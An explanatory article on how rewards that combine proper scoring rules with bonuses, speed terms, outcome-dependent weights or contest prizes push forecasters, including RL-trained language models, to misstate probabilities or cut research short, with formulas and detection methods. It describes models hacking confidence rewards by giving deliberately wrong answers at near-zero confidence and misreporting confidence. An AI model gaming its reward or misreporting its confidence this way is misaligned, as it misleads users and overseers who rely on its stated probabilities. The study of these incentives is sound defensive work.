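# Detecting distorted probability reports in forecasters trained on combined scores

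## Forecasts, beliefs and combined scores

A probability forecaster, which may be a person or a language model, states how likely an event is before the outcome is known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as reporting probabilities for something not yet observed, using only information available before the moment of decision. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number, which can determine a person's pay or serve as a training reward for a model. Under some scoring rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Many rewards now in use add other measures, such as speed, to this score or multiply it by them. A forecaster may then get a higher reward by stating a probability it does not believe or by ending its research too soon.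 Several tests might expose this behavior, but there is no agreement on which to trust.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing this year. Her pay combines an accuracy score, which counts double if the bill passes early, with a speed bonus for every hour of research she skips. The doubling gives her a reason to overstate the bill's chance of passing. If she puts the chance of early passage at 20%, her best report is 75%, according to a formula that Hoga and Lehmann (2026) derive in *Time preference effects in forecasting* for forecasters who value early pay more highly. The bonus gives her a reason to stop reading while another article could still change her mind.

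Her client sees only the 75% forecast. She may believe it, she may believe 70% and have added five points for the money, or she may have skipped the article that would have lowered her estimate to 40%. If the bill passes, the client still can't tell which is true, because a single success is compatible with all three.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is $q$. By her own lights, the score she should expect is

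$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term of the second line depends on the report, and it is zero only when $p=q$. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%. Exaggerating is therefore worse on average, but on any one question it will probably score better, because the event happens seven times in ten, and each time 90% scores 0.01 against 0.09 for 70%.

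The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect and lower values are worse. The penalty for a confident wrong forecast has no limit, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. A forecaster who said 99% for an event that did not occur gets a logarithmic score of about −4.6, and one who said 99.9% gets about −6.9.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. Profit from trading on forecasts lacks this property. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, points out that a trader can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certain events, whatever the quality of the predictions.

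### Training a model on resolved questions

To train language models to forecast, trainers use questions whose answers they know but the model does not. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 such questions drawn from news events. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The model received news published up to 15 January, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It did this eight times for each question, and each answer earned a reward based on the outcome.

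The training step then compares the answers with one another. Suppose there are three answers instead of eight, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of about −0.19. The update makes answers like 60% and 80% more likely, because they beat the average, and answers like 40% less likely. If the event had not happened, the 80% answer would have become less likely. If questions of this sort come out "yes" 70% of the time, the updates toward higher and lower answers balance at about 70%.

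Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards each sampled answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question. Turtel and colleagues used a variant that omits GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards within each group. They also left out the common penalty for drifting away from the original model, reasoning that it would sacrifice forecast quality to keep the model close to the original. So a trainer can start with a strictly proper score and still weaken its incentive through the training procedure. The training loop also uses only the reported number and the outcome, and doesn't measure the model's belief.

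In that experiment, the researchers gave the model its evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had their model find its own, with up to three web searches per question and a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$ for the probability it submitted. A run that ended without a forecast received 0.55. Since a report of 50% guarantees 0.75, the model could always get a higher reward by submitting 50% than by giving no forecast. In this kind of set-up, the reward affects both how much the model reads and what probability it reports.

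### Why trainers combine scores

A combined score is a reward that adds or multiplies several measures. Trainers most often use one because they want both a correct answer and an honest probability. The usual reward for reasoning models is one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. This encourages overconfident guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from this reward. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the average difference between stated confidence and actual success rate was 0.03 with the combined score and 0.37 with the correctness reward alone, while accuracy was similar (62.1% against 63.0%).

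*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the same sum but started instead from a Brier reward, adding an accuracy term to encourage exploration on hard questions. With this term, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and otherwise made low-confidence guesses.

Another reason is that events can take weeks or months to resolve, and the outcome is a noisy guide to the quality of a forecast. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 research runs by advanced agents on 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Runs with detected process errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers therefore use as their reward a combined score that ignores outcomes and includes no proper scoring rule. A second language model grades each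 stage of the research on search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping, and the reward is the average grade, or −1 for a serious fault such as a fabricated fact.

Combined scores can also include speed. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) concerns systems that raise an alarm when a conversation or an AI agent is heading for failure, where a late alarm is of little use. Its objective is a weighted accuracy reward minus a weighted penalty for each step of delay, and a single setting controls the balance between them. *SearchArt* (2026) rewards a search agent for a correct answer and adds a second reward based on the number of turns it takes. This second reward is lower for agents that stop too soon and for agents that repeat themselves without making progress. One measure in *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to AI agents, builds speed into the score itself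 by crediting a forecast on every day it stands, so a good forecast scores higher if it comes early.

Combined scores can have many terms. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum of rewards for format, accuracy, the Brier score, coverage and diversity, and reports that removing the Brier term had little effect or even helped.

An added term does not always distort the reported probabilities. In *ALPHABET*, a method for training forecasting agents, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a Brier reward with a penalty for badly formatted output. The penalty is zero for any valid answer, whatever probability it contains. They prove that the penalty leaves the best forecasting policy unchanged, provided that some best policy can also meet the format rules. Distortion is more likely when the extra term depends on the reported probability, the outcome, or the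 amount of research.

### Evidence, belief and report

Discussions of honest forecasting often fail to distinguish between the probability that the evidence best supports, the probability that the forecaster believes, and the probability that the forecaster reports. The first is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign given the evidence.

Belief is harder to define. Here it means the probability that guides the forecaster's other answers and choices, such as the odds at which she would bet on the bill or the advice she would give a friend whose business depends on it. Hoga and Lehmann can assume that such a probability exists because their theory concerns a self-interested person who knows her own expectation and chooses what to say. Whether a language model has a belief in this sense is disputed. Its written reasoning does not settle the question because, as Xu and colleagues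 note, agents can reach conclusions that their preceding steps do not support.

Ye and colleagues offer a way to measure forecasting losses that avoids the word "belief" entirely. For each date $t$ on which the agent makes a forecast, let $q_t$ be the best possible forecast from all the evidence available by then, $q_t^H$ the best possible forecast from the evidence the agent actually gathered, and $p_t$ its report. Let $D_S(q,p)$ be the expected loss, under a strictly proper score $S$, from reporting $p$ when the outcome follows $q$. If no information about the outcome has leaked to the agent, then

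$$J^{*}-J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(D_S(q_t,q_t^H)+D_S(q_t^H,p_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $J^{*}$ is the expected total score of an ideal forecaster that always reports $q_t$, and $J$ is the agent's own. The first term is the information gap, the loss from not having gathered evidence that was available. The second is the reporting gap, the loss from reporting a probability other than the one the gathered evidence best supports.

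On a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, each gap is a squared difference. Suppose the articles an agent has read support 70%, and one more available article is equally likely to move the best forecast up to 90% or down to 50%. The agent skips it and reports 80%. The information gap is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the reporting gap is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, for a total expected loss of 0.05. Training can shrink the total by improving either part, so a better score alone doesn't show which part improved. Nobody observes $q_t$ or $q_t^H$ directly. The trainer can compute a reward without them, but an auditor has to estimate them to measure each gap.

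Honest mistakes also produce a reporting gap. If the evidence supports 70%, a forecaster that misjudges it and reports its sincere belief of 80% has the same gap as one that believes 70% but reports 80%. A report that differs from the forecaster's belief can also have no gap. If the forecaster believes 60% on the same evidence and a skewed reward raises its report to 70%, the reporting gap is zero.

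### Hedging, extremizing and premature commitment

Hedging means reporting a probability closer to a safe value, often 50%, than the probability one believes. For example, a forecaster is hedging if she believes 70% but says 55% because she would lose her place on the team after a bad miss. For someone who mainly wants to avoid having the worst prediction, the safe value may be the crowd's forecast. Hoga and Lehmann's evidence that people hedge includes experiments by Armantier and Treich from 2013, in which participants hedged when giving probabilities if they had the opportunity.

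Extremizing means reporting a probability closer to 0% or 100% than one believes. In a contest where only the top scorer wins a prize, a forecaster who believes 70% may say 95%, because reporting 70% is unlikely to earn the top score among many competitors.

Both definitions refer to belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 55% when the evidence supports 70% is underconfident but not hedging, even though she reports the same number as the hedger.

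Premature commitment is settling on a forecast before using available evidence that would have improved it. The forecaster with the hourly bonus commits prematurely if she stops after one article and reports the 70% it suggests, when a second article in the same folder would have led her to a better-founded 90%. Her report is honest, and the loss counts toward the information gap, which also includes losses from poor searches that didn't stop early. A short search is weak evidence of premature commitment. In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, training cut search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question while calibration improved, meaning that reported probabilities agreed more closely with how often the events happened. They attribute the drop to fewer repeated queries after empty or filtered results.

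### Four views on detection

A model trained with a proper score may still misreport its probabilities, so auditing it may still be worthwhile. Damani and colleagues prove that their sum of correctness and Brier score is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. But this proof describes the best possible policy, and a finite training run may end at a different one. Turtel and colleagues trained with five strictly proper scores and obtained five differently calibrated models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), however, notes that Damani and colleagues also tried rewards open to gaming and did not show concrete evidence of gaming on practical datasets.

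Others would compare the reported probabilities with outcomes. If events that a forecaster rates at 85% happen only 70% of the time, the reports are too high, regardless of how the reward is thought to affect them. This comparison requires many resolved questions, and a sincere but overconfident forecaster would produce the same pattern.

We can check forecasts for inconsistency without knowing the outcomes. A forecaster who gives a bill an 85% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 30% chance of failing cannot mean both figures. But a forecaster who distorts every answer in a coordinated way would pass the check.

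The remaining proposal, unrewarded elicitation, is to ask for the same probability again with no score given, stated or implied. If the forecaster says 85% when scored and 70% when not, the difference suggests that the reward changed the report. A person can set the incentive aside once it is removed, but a trained model may keep distorting its reports in every setting. In that case, the two answers will agree even though both are distorted.

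## How each kind of combined score changes the best report

An auditor who knows the formula of a reward can work out which distortion it encourages and what traces to look for. The calculation assumes a forecaster who seeks the highest expected reward, which a trained model may do only approximately. Let the reward be the negative of the Brier score plus an extra term, and let $B(p)$ be the amount that a forecaster with belief $q$ expects from the extra term if she reports $p$. Her expected reward is

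$$-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q) + B(p).$$

Where $B$ is smooth, a best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

$$p = q + \tfrac{1}{2}B'(p),$$

where $B'(p)$ is the rate at which the extra term grows as the report rises. A large extra term does no harm to the report if it stays the same whatever she says. In what follows, examples without a named source are original calculations.

### Terms added to the Brier score

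Suppose the forecaster gets a bonus of half a point if her report falls on the right side of 50%. If she believes 70%, she expects to collect the bonus seven times in ten whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%. Only her expected Brier score differs among these reports, and it is best at 70%, so she reports 70%. The bonus is a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one. Adding a proper rule to a strictly proper one always gives a strictly proper rule, because the honest report is among the best under the first and the only best one under the second. Her honest report therefore remains the best one however large the bonus is.

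A bonus that grows with the stated probability is different. Let the forecaster receive $\lambda$ times the probability she gave to whatever happened, which is $\lambda p$ if the event occurs and $\lambda(1-p)$ if it does not. She expects $\lambda[qp+(1-q)(1-p)]$, which has a slope of $\lambda(2q-1)$, so her best report is

$$p = q + \lambda\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 78%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0064 but raises her expected bonus by 0.0128. Every report moves away from 50%, and anyone who believes about 86% or more reports 100%.

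Without the Brier part, the score would be linear, and the best report would be 100% for every belief above 50%. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses this linear score as its example of a scoring rule that is not proper. A trainer can adopt it without noticing by having a model assign a probability to each option, draw its answer at random from those probabilities and earn one point when the answer is right. The model's expected reward is then the probability it gave to the correct option. *SanSi* (2026), which introduces a decision model trained on such probabilities, points out that this reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on one option. It corrects this by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the drawn answer. The training updates then follow the Brier score on average and lead toward the honest probability.

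That remedy depends on the training procedure treating the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it computes an update. A person paid by the same formula could reduce the deduction by spreading her probabilities more evenly. If she believed 70%, her best report would be 60%. So the same reward can make a self-interested forecaster hedge and still train a model toward honest reports.

Trainers who worry about overconfidence might instead penalize extreme reports. With a penalty of $\mu(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$, the best report is

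$$p = \frac{q+\mu/2}{1+\mu},$$

and with $\mu=0.25$ a belief of 70% becomes a report of 66%. The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. If the penalty is $\mu$ times the plain distance from 50%, without squaring, the same $\mu$ turns 70% into 57.5%, and every belief between 37.5% and 62.5% becomes a report of exactly 50%. A forecaster who dislikes uncertain pay will hedge even under the plain Brier score, because a report nearer 50% narrows the difference between her good and bad outcomes. Hoga and Lehmann leave risk aversion out of their model but name it as an additional reason for dishonest forecasts.

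The linear bonus multiplies the best report's distance from 50% by $1+\lambda$, and the squared penalty divides it by $1+\mu$. If a reward contains both with equal weights, the two effects cancel and the best report equals the belief. An auditor who knows the weights can work out the belief from the report. For example, under the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$, a report of 78% can only come from a belief of 70%. The auditor can't do this when several beliefs lead to the same report, as they do at 100% under the linear bonus.

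### Rewards for speed

A time penalty leaves the report honest but shortens the search. The forecaster in the earlier example believes 70% and could read one more article, which is equally likely to move her to 90% or to 50%. If she stops now, she expects a Brier score of 0.21. Reading the article would lower her expected score to 0.17, an improvement equal to the information gap of 0.04 calculated earlier. If the penalty for reading it is 0.03, she reads it. If the penalty is 0.05, she stops. She still reports 70%, because the penalty doesn't depend on her report.

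Her forecasts would stay perfectly calibrated, so comparing them with outcomes would reveal no problem. The loss would be visible only by comparing them with those of a forecaster who had read the second article.

Multiplying the score by a speed factor has the same effect if the factor depends on time alone. Suppose the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, reduced by a tenth for each further article the forecaster reads. Her expected reward is 0.79 if she stops and $0.9 \times 0.83 \approx 0.75$ if she reads on, so she stops and reports 70%. If the trainer instead applies the same factor to the negative Brier score, each article shrinks the penalty by a tenth, so she has a reason to keep reading after she has stopped learning anything.

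The best report changes when only confident forecasts qualify for the speed reward. Suppose a client pays a bonus of 0.04 for a forecast made within the first hour, but only if it is 90% or more, because the client can't act on a less confident one. A forecaster who believes $q$ loses $(0.9-q)^2$ by saying 90%. This loss is smaller than the bonus for every belief between 70% and 90%, so forecasters in this range say 90%. At 70%, the loss equals the bonus. Forecasters who believe 90% or more can collect the bonus by reporting honestly.

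In general, a bonus of $b$ raises the best report to 90% for every belief between $0.9-\sqrt{b}$ and 0.9. Because of the square root, even a bonus of 0.01, a hundredth of the worst possible Brier score, turns a belief just above 80% into a report of 90%. With a bonus of 0.04, reports would bunch at 90%, with none between 70% and 90%. If the underlying beliefs were spread evenly over that range, the events behind these inflated reports would happen about 80% of the time. The client also couldn't tell a belief of 72% from one of 88%, because both would be reported as 90%.

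The same bonus can lead the forecaster to stop researching early. If the bonus is 0.04 and she hasn't read the second article, she expects a net loss of 0.21 if she claims 90% immediately and 0.17 if she reads the article and misses the deadline, so she reads it. Once the bonus exceeds 0.08, she skips the article and claims 90%, which adds a reporting gap to the information gap.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

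A weight that depends on what happens is more harmful than one that depends on time alone. Let the Brier score count $w_1$ times if the event happens and $w_0$ times if it does not. The best report is then

$$p = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}.$$

If the score has the same weight whether or not the event happens, the best report doesn't change. Doubling the weight for when the event happens doubles the odds that the forecaster reports. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely then reports 82%, because the odds go from 7:3 to 14:3.

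Hoga and Lehmann apply this to forecasters who prefer to be paid sooner. Many platforms reward a forecast as soon as the outcome is known. An event that may happen early then brings an early reward, whereas a non-event brings a reward only at the deadline. If the forecaster values early pay at $1+r$ times late pay, and $P$ is the probability that the event happens early, her best report under the Brier score is

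$$p = \frac{q + Pr}{1 + Pr}.$$

In the bill example, $q$ was 0.7, $P$ was 0.2 and the doubled pay meant $r=1$, which gave a report of 75%. $P$ and $r$ affect the report only through their product, so a milder preference of $r=0.5$ gives the same 75% if the chance of early passage is 40%. The formula gives the honest report if she doesn't care when she is paid or if the event cannot happen early.

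The direction reverses for events that can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. Asked whether the bill will fail, the same forecaster would say 25% although she believes 30%. Her two reports add up to 100%, so a test that compares answers with their complements would not detect the distortion. For some questions the direction is unclear. Hoga and Lehmann's example is whether a certain person will succeed a company's chief executive, since the person's appointment could confirm this early and their death could rule it out early.

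Impatience also distorts forecasts of when an event will happen. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster does best by shifting probability from later dates to earlier ones. In their example, she thinks the event is equally likely to happen at any time within a period. If the period is a year and pay at its end is worth 37% of pay today ($r=1$ in their continuous version), she should report a 62% chance that the event happens in the first half, even though she believes the chance is 50%. With unlimited impatience, she would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

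These results are cases of an older theorem by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which Hoga and Lehmann cite. A strictly proper score generally stops being proper when different outcomes are weighted differently. Such weights can come from things other than pay. For example, a commentator whose forecasts attract attention only after a crisis has a reason to predict crises. Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and prefer asking whether the event will happen by a fixed date and paying nobody before then. Larger rewards for late outcomes would also work, but only if the organizer knew how impatient each forecaster was.

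The theorem explains why adding an accuracy bonus is safe and multiplying by accuracy is not. Suppose the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$ if the report is on the right side of 50% and zero if it is on the wrong side. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely and reports anything above 50% gets nothing if it doesn't happen, however cautious her report. Her exact report affects her reward only if the event happens, so her best report is 100%.

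Outcome-dependent weights can also enter through the training algorithm. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group's reports are all close to 70%, a report one point higher loses more than twice as much under the Brier score when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. The spread of rewards differs in the same proportion, so dividing by it makes the loss and the gain equal. For an event that happens seven times in ten, the updates therefore keep pushing the report toward 100%, as the linear score would. This reasoning holds for reports that are close together. Turtel and colleagues left out the division, as did Damani and colleagues, who said that leaving it out might help on examples where the model is extremely miscalibrated.

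### The case of Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform from which the company Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters", had a flaw of this kind. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that its score was improper. The score averaged the Brier scores of a forecaster's successive reports over the time a question was open, then multiplied the result by the share of that time in which she had a forecast standing. When a question resolved early, the average covered fewer days, so each day counted for more.

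Their example is a question planned to run for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens after two weeks, and if it does not happen then, it never will. The forecaster reports $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks make up her whole score, but if it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. Her best report is

$$p = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}} \approx 0.74.$$

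She believes the probability is 10%, but the weighted formula, with $w_1=1$ and $w_0=2/52$, gives a best report of 74%. The distortion grows as the early period becomes a smaller part of the whole. For a belief of 1% and an event that can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the formula gives about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, which appears to be an arithmetic error, but their conclusion that the incentive can become extreme still holds.

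In a second example, the event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of the period and no chance after that. The best early report is 75%, which has an expected score of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for the honest report of 60% (lower is better). Under an ordinary Brier score, the honest report would do better, with 0.24 against 0.2625. The platform's score therefore rewarded extremizing, which means moving a forecast further from 50%. Analysts have found that extremizing a crowd's average forecast improves its score. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that some of this benefit came from the scoring flaw, though they guess that the effect was small.

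The fix is to weight each question's score by the share of its planned time that it stayed open, so a question that resolves after a tenth of that time counts for a tenth of a full question. Each day then has a fixed weight, as if it were a separate question with its own Brier score, so the sum is proper. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem. It said it had raised the issue during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, but that the other participants had voted against a correction.

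Sempere and Lawsen do not think forecasters deliberately inflated their early reports. Forecasters who happen to exaggerate can rise in the rankings, and others can learn to exaggerate by treating their scores as feedback. Neither requires anyone to calculate the best report or to hold a belief that differs from it.

### Contests for the best score

A prize for the top scorer also makes a proper score improper. Suppose ten people forecast an event, and nine of them report 70%. The tenth also believes the probability is 70%. If she reports 70%, she ties with the others and has a one-in-ten chance of winning the prize in a draw. If she reports 71%, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which she believes is 70% likely. Her rivals can reason the same way, so the reports move away from 70%.

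*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) analyzes the equilibria of these contests, meaning sets of strategies in which no entrant gains by changing only her own. With enough entrants, in every equilibrium where entrants don't randomize, each entrant reports 0% or 100% on every event, and at least one entrant predicts each possible combination of outcomes. The winner's report then reveals little about the probabilities, though the entrants' reports as a whole can still be informative. In large contests where all entrants randomize in the same way, the chance that an entrant picks a given combination differs from that combination's probability by at most one divided by the number of entrants.

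Real contestants reason about their rivals. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes a contest winner who modelled the probability of each game's outcome and the likely entries of his competitors, then optimized his own entry against both. This hurts the organizer because the reports are not truthful and the forecasters spend effort on strategy that could have gone into better forecasts.

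Adding questions weakens the incentive to distort but does not necessarily remove it. Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests with numerical questions in which one forecaster knew the true distributions and competed against 30 others. Over five questions, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her forecasts. By about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller. In a separate simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% at random reached the top five more often than equally skilled honest ones.

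A forecaster who is far ahead of her rivals has the opposite incentive, however many questions there are. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a leader who knows the true probability of every event while her rivals know nothing and say about 50%. If there are at least 32 events, each with a 90% chance of going the way she expects, she is more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting anything close to 90%, even though reporting 70% lowers her expected score. Against rivals who say exactly 50%, she loses the contest with reports of 90% if more than 30% of the events go against her, but with reports of 70% she loses only if more than 40% do.

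Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants stay roughly honest if they are close in skill and unsure enough of each other's reports and of the outcomes. They expect that a larger group of good forecasters would still extremize, because each has to beat the best of the others. Sempere and Lawsen discuss weakening this incentive with a lottery that gives forecasters more tickets for better scores. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, forecasters have little reason to work, and if it rises too steeply, the incentive to extremize returns.

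Model training can also contain contests. A trainer who tests many versions of a model on a few dozen questions and keeps the top scorer favors versions that extremize and get lucky. GRPO's comparison within a group is not this kind of contest. Without the rescaling, it only subtracts the average score, so each answer's advantage still rises steadily with its own score.

### When the forecaster also chooses the answer

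A score that encourages honest probabilities can still distort which questions a forecaster answers and which answers she gives. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, so she does better to skip such questions. A language model that answers an open question and states its confidence, and is scored only on the Brier score, can get a perfect 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of 0%. An honest 60% on a serious answer has an expected score of 0.24.

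The combined score in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, removes this option by adding a point for a correct answer. Their proof has two steps. The point does not depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer the best confidence is still the honest one. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward with honest confidence is

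$$q - q(1-q) = q^2.$$

This expected score rises with $q$, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest one. It is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong.

The second step fails if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right is then worth $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, is worth 0. The model therefore scores higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving two points for a correct answer instead of one would lower this threshold to about 31%, but Damani and colleagues prove that no finite number of points removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

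The Brier score also becomes unsafe if its weight is too large. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.4 - 2 \times 0.24 = -0.08$, so a surely wrong answer, which scores 0, is again the better choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this behavior confidence reward hacking and gives a general test for it, which also covers correctness rewards that vary with the stated confidence. To pass, a reward must make honest confidence the best report for any given answer, and a right answer at almost zero confidence must score at least as much as a wrong one. With equal weights, both score zero, so RLCR only just passes. With a Brier weight of 2, the right answer scores −1 and the reward fails. Models trained on rewards that fail the test hacked them selectively on practical datasets.

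On a yes-or-no question, the model can't protect its calibration score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong. "Yes" and "no" carry the same uncertainty, so the calibration term treats them alike and only the point for correctness favors one over the other. The danger is greatest with open questions, where the model can give a surely wrong answer such as "Unknown".

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, wanted a clearer margin between right and wrong answers for agents that use search tools. One of their rewards lowers the Brier weight to 1/3, which keeps the best confidence honest and gives a right answer at least 2/3 of a point. Another pays $1+\beta_1(1-(1-p)^2)$ for a right answer at confidence $p$ and $-\beta_2 p^2$ for a wrong one. It guarantees that every right answer beats every wrong one, but the two weights act in the same way as $w_1$ and $w_0$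 above, and the best confidence is

$$p=\frac{\beta_1 q}{\beta_1 q+\beta_2(1-q)}.$$

The best report is honest only if $\beta_1=\beta_2$. If the weight for wrong answers is twice the weight for right answers, a model with a 70% chance of being right scores best by stating 54%. If it is half, the best report is 82%. Setting the weights unequally removes the incentive to fail on purpose but gives the model a reason to misstate its confidence.

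*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives a practical interpretation of correctness plus Brier. In it, each user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence reaches their own threshold $t$. An answer they act on earns $1-t$ if it is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong, and an answer they ignore earns nothing. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward at confidence $p$ is $p-p^2/2$ for a right answer and $-p^2/2$ for a wrong one, which is half the reward in RLCR. If every user had a threshold of 80%, the reward for a given outcome would depend only on whether the report reached 80%. The score would still be proper, but it would give the model no incentive to distinguish 85% from 95%.

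### What each distortion would leave behind

The table lists the trace that each score would leave if forecasters followed its incentive fully and their beliefs were well calibrated.

| Combined score | Distortion at the best report | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Brier plus a bonus for the right side of 50% | None | None |
| Brier plus a linear reward ($\lambda=0.4$) | Extremizing: 70% becomes 78% | Events happen less often than high reports imply and more often than low ones imply; many reports of 0% and 100% |
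| Brier plus a squared penalty for distance from 50% ($\mu=0.25$) | Hedging: 70% becomes 66% | Events happen more often than high reports imply and less often than low ones imply |
| Brier plus an early bonus of 0.04 for reports of 90% or more | Beliefs from 70% to 90% become 90% | Reports bunch at 90%, with a gap just below |
| Brier minus a cost for time | Honest report, shorter search | Good calibration, but unread evidence would have improved the forecast |
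| Brier with more weight on early outcomes | 70% becomes 75% if the event can happen early | Reports too high for events that can happen early, too low for events that can only be ruled out early |
| Brier averaged over a shortened period | 10% can become 74% | High reports when a question opens, which fall as time passes |
| Prize for the top score | Extremizing by most entrants, hedging by a clear leader | Reports that change with the number and strength of rivals |
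| Correctness plus Brier, with a Brier weight of at most 1 | None | None |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score, or with a Brier weight above 1 | Honest confidence in a deliberately wrong answer | Wrong or empty answers at almost 0% confidence on hard questions |

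## The case that a proper score is protection enough

Each false probability in the table above increases the model's expected reward because the reward as a whole is not proper. This suggests that the trainer can guard against misreporting without auditing the forecasts, by keeping the whole reward proper so that the model can't gain from a false report.

Suppose a model habitually reports 80% when the evidence it has read supports 70%. Under the Brier score, the habit adds an average penalty of 0.01 per question. Training makes better-rewarded answers more likely, so it should gradually remove the habit. The score penalizes an honest mistake as much as an exaggeration of the same size, so the argument doesn't depend on what the model believes. A trainer can also check the incentive from the formula alone, before training starts. If a trained model still distorts its reports, a defender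 of this view looks for the fault in the reward, for example in a bonus or a weight that depends on the outcome.

The argument assumes that training updates follow the reward, and that training lasts long enough, on enough questions, for small penalties to matter. Experiments with proper rewards partly support the argument, but either assumption can fail.

### Results with proper rewards

The clearest comparison comes from Damani and colleagues, who tested RLCR, their sum of correctness and Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, once with RLCR and once with correctness alone. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, in a third of the questions each, so a well-calibrated model had to be more confident on some questions than on others.

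The calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right or the events happen) was 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for the model trained with RLCR. The first model got 63% of its answers right, so an error of 0.37 is consistent with it claiming almost 100% confidence every time. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time.

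Most of this improvement came from the reward rather than from the prompt, which has the RLCR model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, its error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

On six unfamiliar question sets, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.21, seven times its error on HotpotQA. This was still much better than 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the untrained model. The RLCR model had been trained on only one kind of question, although the proof that honest confidence is best applies to any question.

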